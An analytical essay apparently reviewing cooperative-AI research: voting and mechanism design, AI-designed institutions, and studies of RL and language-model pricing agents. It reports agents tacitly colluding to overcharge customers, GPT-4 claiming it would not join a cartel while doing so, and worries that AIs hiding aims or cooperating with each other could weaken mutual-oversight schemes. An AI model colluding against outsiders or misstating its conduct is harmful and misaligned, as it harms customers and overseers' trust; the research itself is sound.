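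A bargaining protocol is an institution too. It specifies which messages the parties may send and what those messages mean, and it can also determine who benefits. In the earlier example, the seller would accept as little as 80 for a machine that the buyer values at 100. Suppose the protocol allows one final offer. If the seller makes it, the price will be close to 100, and if the buyer makes it, close to 80. They reach a deal either way, but whoever makes the offer gets nearly all of the gain.

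Reputation systems, such as the ratings on eBay and Amazon, give strangers the benefits of repeated interaction. Suppose a trader plays the Prisoner's Dilemma above with a new partner each time, and partners cooperate only with traders who have a clean record. If each trade counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, an honest trader's future trades are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. Cheating brings an extra 0.5 now, so it isn't worthwhile if the chance of getting a bad record is at least 0.5/9, or one in 18. This assumes that a cheat can't start again under another name, so these systems also need a way to verify identity.

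### Voting, dividing and telling the truth

Centralised institutions have an authority that can set the rules. Much of the theory behind them comes from social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Combining them can be difficult even with only three voters. Suppose the voters rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever option the group picks, a majority would rather have another.

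Arrow's theorem, named after the economist Kenneth Arrow, shows how general the problem is. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking and also meet these conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

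Researchers have since found many usable rules by relaxing Arrow's assumptions. One way is to restrict the preferences people can have. Suppose three colleagues are choosing an office temperature. Their ideals are 18, 20 and 24 degrees, and each is less happy the further the temperature is from their ideal. Taking the median gives 20. The colleague who wants 24 gains nothing by claiming to want 30, because the median stays at 20. If the rule took the average instead, the same lie would raise the temperature from 20.7 to 22.7.

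Other work is about finding fair ways to divide things. In "cut and choose", one person cuts a cake and the other picks a piece, so the cutter has reason to make the pieces equally good. The Shapley value divides what a team earns by averaging what each member adds over every order in which they could have joined. If A would earn 10 alone, B would earn 20 alone and together they earn 50, A adds 10 by joining first and 30 by joining second. A therefore gets the average, 20, and B gets the remaining 30. Dafoe and colleagues include such methods because a division that seems unfair can end cooperation.

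Mechanism design starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules that lead self-interested people to produce it, ideally by telling the truth. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three bidders value a painting at 100, 80 and 50. If all bid honestly, the first wins, pays 80 and gains 20. Bidding 90 instead would change nothing, and bidding 70 would lose the painting. The second bidder could win by bidding 110, but would then pay 100 for something they value at 80. Nobody gains by lying, and the painting goes to the person who values it most. If winners paid their own bids, as in an ordinary auction, the first bidder would have to guess how far below 100 to bid, and might guess wrong.

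Rules that give people no reason to lie can require outside money, as the sale of the machine shows. Suppose the sale goes ahead whenever the buyer's stated limit is above the seller's, and the buyer pays the seller's stated limit while the seller receives the buyer's. Neither can improve their price by lying, so the seller states 80 and the buyer states 100. The buyer then pays 80 and the seller receives 100, so somebody else has to supply the missing 20, which is the whole gain from the sale. Dafoe and colleagues refer to several impossibility results about what rules can achieve when people act strategically.

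### Letting AI design the rules

One direction Dafoe and colleagues recommend is for people to state what an institution should achieve and leave the design to an AI system. Such a system could use much richer information than a ballot contains. For instance, the online platform Polis tries to model people's preferences partly from opinions they write in their own words.

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" warns that machine-designed institutions may perform better but be harder to understand and to prove things about. It asks whether people value democratic procedures for their results or for being simple and transparent, and takes growing mistrust of elections in several countries as evidence for the latter. This evidence is weak, since many of the elections people mistrust already use simple counting rules. The mistrust suggests that people care whether they can trust the process, but simplicity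 alone evidently doesn't ensure that they do.

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" cites an early example of the proposal, *The AI Economist* (2020), in which Zheng, Trott and colleagues trained a system, the planner, to set taxes in a simulated economy. Four agents collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins, and the more skilled agents earn more per house. At the start of each of ten tax periods, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and the revenue is shared equally among the agents. The agents learn to earn as much as they can for their effort, while the planner learns to maximise equality multiplied by total income. Equality is defined as 1 minus the Gini index, a standard measure of income inequality.

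The planner scored 16% higher on equality times income than the next best system, which used a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Compared with an economy without taxes, equality was 47% higher and total income 11% lower. The planner did well even though agents learned to reduce their taxes by alternating between high and low incomes. But the comparison with Saez's formula favours the planner, which was trained to maximise this score, while the formula has a different aim and is meant for an economy with a single tax period.

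The advantage over Saez's formula on this score disappeared when paid online workers played a simplified version of the game, without trading and under a fixed tax schedule taken from the AI experiments. The schedule did better than Saez's only on a measure that gives more weight to poorer players. The human players also blocked one another's access to resources, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. Zheng and colleagues wrote that they did not endorse the schedule for real-world use.

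In the follow-up, *The AI Economist* (2021), the planner beat Saez's formula on equality times income by over 12% with four agents and by 8.6% with ten. *TaxAgent* (2025) used a language model as the planner and also reported a better social outcome than Saez's formula, again in simulation. The experiment with people is a reason not to expect such leads to carry over to real taxpayers.

### Redistribution that people vote for

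Zheng and colleagues chose the planner's goal themselves. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, instead trained a system to win votes. In the study's investment game, one of four players receives 10 coins a round and the other three receive between 2 and 10 each, depending on the version. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund, which grows by 60%. A redistribution rule then divides the fund.

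If everyone receives an equal share, a coin put into the fund brings the group 1.6 but its contributor only 0.4, so the players face a social dilemma. The researchers compared their system with equal sharing and two other rules. The table shows what each of the four would pay out if the richer player put in 5 of 10 coins and each of the others put in both of their 2 coins, making a fund of 17.6.

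| Rule | Richer player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Proportional to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Proportional to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The system first learned from networks that imitated human players and their votes. New groups of people then played ten rounds under its rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted on which to play again. Each rule's chance of being used matched its share of the votes, so a rule with three of the four votes had a 75% chance. Under this lottery, nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

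The system's rule won 66.2% of votes against equal shares, 60.8% against payment by coins and 54.5% against payment by fraction. When starting amounts were most unequal, it won 47.4% against payment by fraction, which was statistically a tie.

Learning from real behaviour made the original system's rule more popular. Koster and colleagues trained another system on simulated players who only maximised their earnings. When starting amounts were unequal, this second system paid mostly the three poorer players, who held a majority of the votes. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, and 57.2% of people preferred the original system's rule. In a further test, 63.3% preferred the original rule to decisions by human referees, who had practised for about an hour and earned money for each vote they won.

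The successful rule pays people roughly in proportion to the fraction of their coins they contribute, but gives almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. It doesn't depend on earlier rounds, so the researchers could draw the whole rule as a chart. In this case, a machine-designed institution was both popular and easy to inspect. A rule for a real economy would need far more than four contributions as inputs, and might not be so simple.

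A system that aims to win a majority can neglect a minority. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest adding protections for minorities, similar to those in law, to the system's goal. They reject "AI government" and describe the method as a way to develop policies, which elected representatives would then decide whether to adopt.

### A mediator with an election inside

The institutions in both experiments moved money, while *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested one that handles opinions. The system is called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people deliberating rationally under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tantum Collins, who co-wrote the agenda, also co-wrote this paper.

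About five people each write a short, private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. A voting rule then combines the predicted rankings in a way that keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The people rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner, and the system produces revised versions for another vote.

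The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups, and participants preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a bonus for winning, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than a professional. The machine's statements were also longer, though people still endorsed them more after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but saw no reliable difference in how fairly they summarised the opinions.

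Discussions with the machine also brought people closer together. The gap between the majority's and minority's shares of a group grew by about eight percentage points. In a group of five, one person joining the majority widens this gap by 40 points, so the average effect is like one person switching in every five discussions. The gap didn't change when people only read and rated one another's opinions. But groups also converged in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from this kind of mediation rather than from the AI.

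Tessler and colleagues measured where each statement fell between agreeing and disagreeing to see whose views it reflected. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Even so, people's own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The team repeated the experiment with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who discussed nine questions over three weeks. Agreement within groups rose again. On some questions, opinion also moved in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, for instance, while views on Brexit didn't change. Unlike a real citizens' assembly, this one heard no expert testimony, and the machine can't check facts.

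Critics have questioned whether agreement is the right goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argued in 2025 that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's autonomy. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine gives people a secondary role. Tessler and colleagues had already argued that a statement can describe continuing disagreement, and that people may endorse it because the process was fair. This defence is reasonable, but it means that a high endorsement rate doesn't necessarily show agreement about what to do. Curto (2026), in *KITA AI*, describes a system that avoids the problem by treating failure to agree as a result to report. Its language-model agents argue from the viewpoints of different groups, and it gives policymakers the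 reasons behind each position.

The agenda's concern about transparency also applies here. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) concede that the opacity of language models can undermine the legitimacy of what they produce. They respond by pointing to the simulated election, which contributed most to the statements' popularity in earlier tests. Its designers can state the voting rule openly and change it, for example to give minorities more weight. This makes the counting transparent, but the votes are still a neural network's predictions, so the paper also proposes monitoring the models continuously. When participants rank the drafts themselves, they can at least reject the result.

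Some people may not want AI mediation at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that some groups can be much less willing to accept it, even if it handles arguments better.

Local governments in Britain have begun to try AI-supported deliberation. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a €1 million trial that the think tank is running with Camden and South Staffordshire councils. More than 1,200 Camden residents took part in the first phase, which asked about adult social care. That is far more than a typical citizens' assembly can hold, but turnout doesn't show whether the process improves decisions.

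However fast the mediator works, people still have to read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. These representatives would need to disagree as much as the people they represent, but *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they would. Its main test used 100 groups working on a reasoning problem, so the size of the effect could be quite different for political questions, which may have no correct answer to converge on.

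## Whether more cooperative competence is good for everyone

Better bargaining, more credible promises and better-designed institutions help the people who use them, but may leave others worse off. The same skills can also be used harmfully. Dafoe and colleagues describe three kinds of harm their research programme could cause, but argue that the benefits are probably larger.

### How cooperation can do harm

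The most obvious harm is to people outside the cooperating group. Cryptocurrencies, hidden online markets and reputation systems help criminals trust one another. Interest groups work together to transfer wealth to themselves without producing any, which economists call rent seeking. A more united country may be more dangerous to its rivals. Collusion also removes competition that benefits everyone else by making people work harder, revealing private information and directing resources to good uses. Societies therefore forbid firms from fixing prices, and journals forbid reviewers from asking authors for money.

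Greater cooperative competence may also lead to coercion, which Dafoe and colleagues define as getting something from others through threats or force. Anyone who knows what a partner wants also knows what would hurt them. An agent that learns to make honest messages believable also learns something about lying. Commitment devices work for threats as well as promises, and a person who understands institutions could design one to make people obey.

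Cooperation also often depends on coercion and competition, so they cannot simply be removed. A contract works because each party accepts punishment for breaking it. Most people want the state to have a monopoly on violence, and want parents to be able to stop a child from running into the road. Competition between groups may also be one of the best ways to teach cooperation within them, since the task gets harder as the opponents improve. But training agents this way will probably make them better at fighting too.

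Despite these harms, Dafoe and colleagues propose the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial", which states that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill are usually "on net, broadly welfare improving". The hypothesis allows for exceptions and for some people to lose out, and it does not cover skill that only a few people acquire. They support it with two theoretical arguments and one historical argument.

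### Do the gains outweigh the harm to outsiders?

Cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues call this benefit the first-order effect and treat harm to outsiders as a second-order effect. They think that if nearly everyone becomes better at cooperating, the total direct gains will often exceed the total harm. They say this depends on the circumstances and leave it as an open question for research.

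"Second-order" describes how the harm arises, and says nothing about its size. A market that economists often use to test pricing software gives an example. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. If each sets the price that is best for it given the other's, both charge about 1.47. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92. At a price of $p$, the customers' surplus, meaning what they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay, is

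$$S(p) = 0.25\,\ln\!\left(1 + 2e^{(2-p)/0.25}\right).$$

If the firms collude perfectly, their combined profit rises by 0.229, from 0.446 to 0.675, and their customers' surplus falls by 0.388, from 0.715 to 0.327. The customers, who are outside the collusion, therefore lose about 1.7 for every 1 the firms gain.

More cooperation could in principle fix this. If the customers paid the firms 0.3 to keep charging 1.47, both sides would do better than under the cartel. But two firms can coordinate far more easily than thousands of customers, even if every customer bargains as skilfully as the firms do.

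### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether software would learn to collude in this market without instructions and without any communication except the prices themselves. Each firm used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table of estimates of how much long-run profit will follow from each price it could charge, given the prices both firms charged in the previous period. After each period it updates one entry:

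$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right].$$

Here $s$ stands for the previous prices, $a$ for the price the program chose, $\pi$ for the profit it made and $s'$ for the prices that resulted. The weight on future profit is $\delta$, usually 0.95, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly new experience replaces old. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.15 and the program's current estimate of the value of a price cut is 6. The cut earns 0.4 at once but starts a price war, after which the program's highest estimate for any next price is 5. The new estimate for the cut is 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × (0.4 + 0.95 × 5), or about 5.87. The price war has lowered the estimate slightly, although the program has no concept of a price war.

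The programs chose among 15 prices, at first randomly and then experimenting less and less. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times and measured profits on a scale from 0% at the competitive level to 100% at the monopoly level. Over a wide range of settings for learning and experimentation, average profits were between 70% and 90%. In the setting they studied most closely, two firms reached 85%, three reached 64% and four reached 56%. In older experiments with people who could not talk to each other, two sellers often colluded but four almost never did. Some newer experiments, however, have found groups of three or four people doing about as well as the programs.

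High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might have overlooked a profitable price cut. The researchers therefore forced one trained program to undercut the other for one period. The other program cut its price in the next period, and in most cases both had returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the researchers reduced the weight the programs gave to future profits to 0.35, profits fell to 16%, roughly as the theory of repeated games predicts. The programs had learned by trial and error to punish and forgive, much as tit-for-tat does, and the skill that sustains cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma harmed customers here by keeping prices high.

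Learning was very slow, taking 850,000 periods in a typical setting, or about eight years at five minutes per period. The strategies the programs learned were also specific to one partner. When the researchers paired programs from different runs, profits at first dropped from 85% to about 20%, although they recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Some economists doubt that such results are always collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports their finding that too little exploration, or the learning rule itself, can produce similar prices.

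### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need a long training period in each new market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw the last 100 periods and its own notes, and was told to maximise long-run profit. They ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each. One added that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other that pricing below a competitor usually sells more.

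Both versions led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. Agents whose version mentioned undercutting charged about 1.69 on average, while those whose version mentioned profitability charged more and came close to monopoly profits. A merchant could write either version without intending to collude. Questioning GPT-4 would not have revealed this behavior, since it answered that it would not take part in a cartel.

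The agents may have set high prices partly to avoid a price war. Fish and colleagues went back to early points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. These effects are small, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, so avoiding a price war can be only part of the explanation.

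In February 2026 the researchers repeated the profitability version with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, and profits were 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. This is still a substantial overcharge, but GPT-4 had come closer to monopoly profits, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily collude more. The pattern may be different among people. Fish and colleagues cite a survey in which managers with high cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while less skilled managers favoured undercutting and got into more price wars.

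These experiments mostly used identical agents, and real competitors are unlikely to be identical. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied one feature of the sellers at a time, using the open model DeepSeek-R1. A "patient" agent had instructions to maximise profit over a long period, and a "short-sighted" one did not.

| Sellers | Average price above competitive level |
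|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two patient, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| Two patient, one a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion was much weaker when the sellers differed in patience or information. A difference in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. With five sellers, collusion almost disappeared.

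Other models can collude well in a group of four. Lee put small, cheap models from four companies into a four-seller market for 200 periods. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude captured 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT captured none, because its prices drifted so high that too many customers stopped buying. Mixing the models did not reduce collusion on average, although a market with one seller using each model was less collusive than the average single-model market.

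In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini tended to raise the price, while Claude and DeepSeek charged slightly less and earned more. A regulator who fined only the firm that raised prices would miss the ones that profited most. Models can also collude without setting prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), the models chose how much to sell of several products and divided the market among themselves.

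How a firm uses a model also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could keep prices high if they saw the full history of rivals' prices and chose a new price every period. Agents that received only summaries and revised their pricing plan every 25 periods moved towards competitive prices when they faced copies of themselves.

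Lee cites some evidence from real markets. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that, in places with two stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not after only one had. This fits the experiments, though nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the software did.

### What the law can reach

Competition law generally requires proof of an agreement, and the agents in these experiments never made one. In a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department warned firms that "'The model did it' is not compliance." US senators introduced a bill against algorithmic price fixing in 2024. The Justice Department has also brought a case over information sharing involving RealPage, whose software recommends rents. Keppo and colleagues think their results support this focus on information sharing, since prices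 fell when one seller knew less about the other.

Software does give regulators one advantage. Calvano and colleagues point out that regulators could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated copy of the market, which they can't do with a manager. Bichler and colleagues add that inspecting the model and its instructions would not be enough, because the rest of the set-up also affects prices.

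Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared three remedies using DeepSeek-V3.1 in a version of Fish and colleagues' experiment. Without any remedy, 76% of runs with the profitability instructions ended above the competitive price. A warning in the instructions lowered prices but did not stop the overcharging. Deducting the damages a colluding seller could expect to pay brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding a new competitor that entered at random worked best. This was one model in one simulated market, but it suggests that a skill that harms outsiders under one set of rules may do little harm under another. The hypothesis is more convincing if it is made conditional on the rules, because neither the damages nor the new competitor required customers to become better at bargaining.

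### Do threats cancel out?

Dafoe and colleagues argue that when everyone gets better at coercion, the improvements should largely cancel, just as two chess players who train equally hard gain little advantage over each other. Improvements in cooperation, they argue, add up, and each agent has a reason to help its partners learn. They think the argument is strongest where coercion only moves wealth from one party to another. For destructive threats, they rely on deterrence, and argue that nuclear weapons have not led to more destruction because leaders who have them became much more cautious towards each other.

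The chess comparison holds only if both sides improve by about the same amount at about the same time. If one side improves first, it can exploit its lead, and a rival that expects to fall behind may have reason to attack before it does, as in Powell's account of war.

Equal improvement can be harmful too. In a game of Chicken, both drivers may be able to commit to going straight by throwing out their steering wheels, but they crash if both do it at once. Deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, so a skill that makes surprise attacks more effective weakens deterrence even if both sides have that skill.

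The nuclear record is also too short to settle the matter. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the world would still have had about an even chance of reaching 2020 without one. Few people would call that risk harmless. The claim that coercive gains cancel is reasonable for theft or hard bargaining, where a stronger defence can meet a stronger attack, but seven decades without nuclear war are weak evidence that it holds for threats that could destroy both sides.

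### Does history favour larger groups?

Dafoe and colleagues argue from history that larger cooperative structures have generally done better than smaller parasitic or hostile ones. They infer that better cooperative skills will probably favour cooperation that is larger, more inclusive and more widely beneficial. In evolution, single cells joined into multicellular organisms and individual animals into colonies. In human history, tribes gave way to cities, then to states and eventually to a global economy.

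This evidence comes only from structures that survived. A list of steps from tribes to globalisation leaves out alliances that grew large and then collapsed. A group's survival also doesn't show that it treats its members or neighbours well. Dafoe and colleagues think that competition between groups drove these transitions, so some of the larger groups may have won by conquering or displacing smaller ones.

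Elsewhere in his 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe said that the typical person's health and welfare probably declined between the agricultural revolution and the Industrial Revolution. This is a good counterexample because people built cities and states in that period, two of the steps in the historical argument. Life has improved a great deal since then, but it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from better cooperation and how much from better technology. History is therefore much stronger evidence that cooperation makes groups powerful than that it makes people's lives go well.

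### Those who cannot bargain

Dafoe also compared cooperative skill to trade. When two parties begin to trade, someone who used to do business with one of them may lose out. But everyone can look for another role in the world economy, and he thinks trade eventually benefits nearly everyone.

The comparison leaves out those who can't make deals. Wiblin, the host, mentioned the argument that suffering in factory farms may outweigh everything people have gained in the industrial era. Farmed animals and people who haven't been born yet can't negotiate, so increases in cooperative competence will never reach them, however widely others share the benefits. Whether the hypothesis holds may therefore depend on whose welfare "broadly welfare improving" includes, which Dafoe and colleagues don't specify.

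Dafoe accepted the example and took it as a warning for people. AI systems may cooperate much better with one another than with humans, bargaining at machine speed in their own vocabulary, and people could then stop being trading partners and decision makers. Wiblin described a harsher version in which the machines can make binding promises to one another that people can't match, and use them to keep all the gains for themselves. The pricing experiments are a small example of how this could begin. The agents settled without human help on prices that harmed customers, though they were acting for firms and had no aims of their own.

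AI systems that are better at cooperating with one another could also weaken safety schemes that rely on them to check each other. Dafoe conceded that this was probably one of the research programme's biggest downsides for safety. He said researchers should examine the problem early and judge each part of the programme separately. He also argued that global coordination matters so much that improving cooperative skill is still a good bet.

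The second half of this reply is a judgement about stakes, and someone who thinks collusion among machines is the greater danger could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion. The first half is more useful, because parts of the programme differ in how they would affect the gap between machine-to-machine cooperation and cooperation with humans. Training agents to work with unfamiliar people, as in the Overcooked experiments, should narrow the gap, while programs that read each other's code would widen it unless people could also use them to make their own promises binding.

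### Choosing which skills to build

Dafoe and colleagues suggest favouring skills that help cooperation more than coercion. One candidate is cheap talk, because an agent can ignore messages that don't benefit it. They also suggest tools that make honesty easier than deception, such as trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify what a machine has observed. They tentatively prefer multilateral commitment devices such as contracts, which need everyone's consent, to unilateral ones.

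Cheap talk is safe only for a listener who knows when to ignore it. Lorè and colleagues found that language models often respond to messages that give them little reason to. Ignoring a threat may not help if the other side has already committed to carrying it out. The listener is protected only if the other side knows before committing that the threat will have no effect.

Consent gives better protection, but that protection depends on what happens to a party that refuses. Someone who signs a contract to avoid a beating has agreed only because of the threat. Preferring multilateral devices would also discourage useful one-sided promises, such as Row's in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

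Even where these skills favour cooperation over coercion, they don't protect outsiders. A price-fixing agreement is a multilateral contract to which every party consents. Cheap talk can help sellers reach one. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models could communicate other than through prices, and did so to collude. Honest information can also help a cartel, because its members need to know whether anyone is cheating. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, a tool that let each seller verify the other's prices could well have undone the effect of giving one of them less data.

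## How the agenda divides cooperation from alignment

The pricing agents that overcharged customers mostly followed their instructions to make as much profit as possible. Alignment means making an AI system's aims match what its principal intends, so an alignment researcher would find little to correct in them. Dafoe and colleagues wanted Cooperative AI to focus on the problems that remain when every system serves its own principal faithfully. They warned that without a technically precise scope, the name could blur into "aligned AI", "trustworthy AI" and "beneficial AI".

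### Vertical and horizontal coordination

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish alignment from cooperation by whose preferences count. Vertical coordination has one clear principal, such as a person using an email assistant, whose preferences take priority over the machine's. Horizontal coordination has several principals, such as two drivers at a junction, and everyone's preferences matter.

The sale of the machine can go wrong in either way. The seller would accept 80, the buyer would pay 100, and early delivery would raise their joint gain from 20 to 30. If the seller's delegate learned in training to close as many deals as possible and sells at 81 straight away, the failure is vertical. The seller gets 1 out of a possible 20 and the buyer gets the rest, so the low price doesn't reduce their joint gain. The failure is horizontal if both delegates are completely loyal but neither mentions delivery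 for fear of giving something away. The pair then lose 10, and making the delegates more loyal wouldn't recover it.

Dafoe and colleagues define cooperative AI as a field that "takes the fundamental preferences of agents as given", which leaves the correction of a machine's preferences to alignment researchers. If those researchers can't correct them well enough, they need methods of control to make the person's preferences prevail, but such methods are not cooperative AI's main concern either. If alignment succeeds completely, the person and the machine have pure common interest, which the agenda treats as an edge case.

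A partly aligned machine shares only some of its principal's aims, so the two have mixed motives and could in principle bargain. Suppose a programmer wants an assistant to run 100 tests, and the assistant has acquired a preference for running none. Running 50 might be a fair compromise between equals. But the assistant's preference wasn't supposed to count, so an alignment researcher would see only that the assistant had left half the work undone.

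Agents whose interests fully align still have to work out how to cooperate. The cooks in Overcooked collided even though they shared a goal, and the researcher who was happy to work on either problem still had to find out which one the other preferred. A perfectly aligned assistant also has to understand and communicate with its principal, so those skills belong to both fields. The division is clearer for bargaining, trust between rivals and commitment, which Dafoe and colleagues think alignment research underrates.

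### An assistant with several principals

If the couple in the lopsided concert game share one assistant and ask it to buy the tickets, the problem is both vertical and horizontal. It is vertical because the assistant has to serve them, and horizontal because its two principals want different things. Loyalty isn't enough to determine what the assistant should buy, so it has to choose a welfare function, and the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash rules each ranked a different outcome highest.

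Andrew Critch and David Krueger, two AI safety researchers, had raised this difficulty in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They thought it fairly clear what it means for one system to be aligned with one person, but much less clear what it means with several people. With several systems, "aligned" could also mean either that each system serves its own user or that the systems together have a good effect. They therefore wrote about "delegation" instead.

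By 2026 this was a practical problem for language models. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent with several independent users as a coordinator that must arbitrate between them, rather than a simple delegate. The standard conversation format has room for only one user, so a designer who wants to add more must either put all their messages in the same slot or change the format.

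Ranking the principals is one way to restore a clear vertical order. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a model's developer, the company that deploys it and the person typing may all have a claim on it. A rule could put the developer first and the user last. But whose interests take precedence is a governance decision that better engineering can't settle, and a ranking doesn't help when the principals are equals, like the couple.

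Even an agent with one principal can need both alignment and cooperation skills. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) built a test of 75 tasks in which an agent works for one party while talking to another whose interests may differ, such as a vendor it is negotiating with. The agent must protect its principal's secrets without becoming so cautious that it refuses the principal's legitimate requests. They found that some agents resisted the traps and still did their job, while others refused broadly. Tests with a single exchange missed such failures. *Loyal Agents* (2026) finds that earlier work on alignment, bargaining and conflicts between principals had not jointly covered how an agent protects its principal's interests and secrets under pressure from outsiders.

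The distinction between alignment and cooperation is therefore more useful for classifying questions than for classifying AI systems. Whether the couple's assistant follows the rule it was given is a separate question from whether that rule is fair to both of them. Dafoe and colleagues need not have assumed that any system raises only one of these questions, but they treat an aligned pair of a person and an AI system as a complete unit that can then interact with other pairs, which works only if each system has one principal.

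### Neither sufficient nor necessary

In the February 2025 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe made a stronger claim than the agenda had. He said that alignment is not sufficient for good outcomes and may not even be necessary.

He argued that alignment is not sufficient by imagining a world that has solved alignment but not global coordination. The great powers build AI systems that faithfully serve their interests, but those interests conflict. He argued that the expected harm from nuclear brinkmanship between the United States and the Soviet Union may have been greater than the harm from the world wars. Aligned AI systems would not by themselves stop leaders from taking such risks, or make them cooperate on climate change and pandemics.

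He also mentioned cases where simple programs interacted badly. In the 2010 "flash crash," trading algorithms set off a sell-off that wiped out trillions of dollars on paper before emergency rules stopped it. Booksellers' pricing programs have pushed a book's price into the millions. Suppose one program always charges 1% less than its rival, and the rival always charges 25% more than the first. Each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, so a $50 book passes $1 million in 47 rounds.

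These cases are weak evidence for his claim. No bookseller wants to ask a million dollars for a paperback, and a program that understood its owner's wishes would have stopped long before, so the failure was partly vertical. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a better example. In a one-shot game, two perfectly aligned delegates will both defect unless they can commit to cooperating. Each makes the move its principal would have chosen, but both principals end up worse off than if both delegates had cooperated.

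Poor coordination can also weaken human control. Wiblin worried that AI-run militaries could go through a crisis in minutes that would have taken people days or weeks. Dafoe agreed that people should review decisions more carefully when the stakes are high. But review takes time, and a state that keeps human review may lose to one that doesn't. Two states that would both prefer to keep people in charge might each give up human review unless they can agree to keep it.

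Dafoe argued that alignment isn't necessary by asking listeners to suppose that researchers have solved 90% of it. In this scenario, AI systems behave as intended within certain limits, and everyone knows not to trust them beyond those limits. A world that could coordinate would use the systems only where they were safe. It could also appoint a reasonable decision maker to weigh the risks, which is why Dafoe called global coordination almost necessary and sufficient for a good outcome.

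The example assumes a good deal of alignment and that people know its limits. If a system can hide its aims, a possibility Dafoe raised elsewhere in the interview, even a perfectly united world could deploy it by mistake. Appointing a decision maker makes the choice legitimate but doesn't reveal the system's aims. If researchers had made no progress on alignment, a coordinated world could avoid disaster only by leaving powerful systems unused and giving up their benefits. The argument still shows that coordination can make up for imperfect alignment by giving people the option to wait.

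It is also an argument for global coordination, which is different from research on cooperative AI. Governments have reached treaties without AI. If they use AI delegates or mediators to reach one, each must first trust that its delegate is loyal and that the mediator has no hidden aims. Progress on horizontal problems through AI therefore depends on a fair amount of success on vertical ones, even if coordination by other means does not.

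### Many people, many machines

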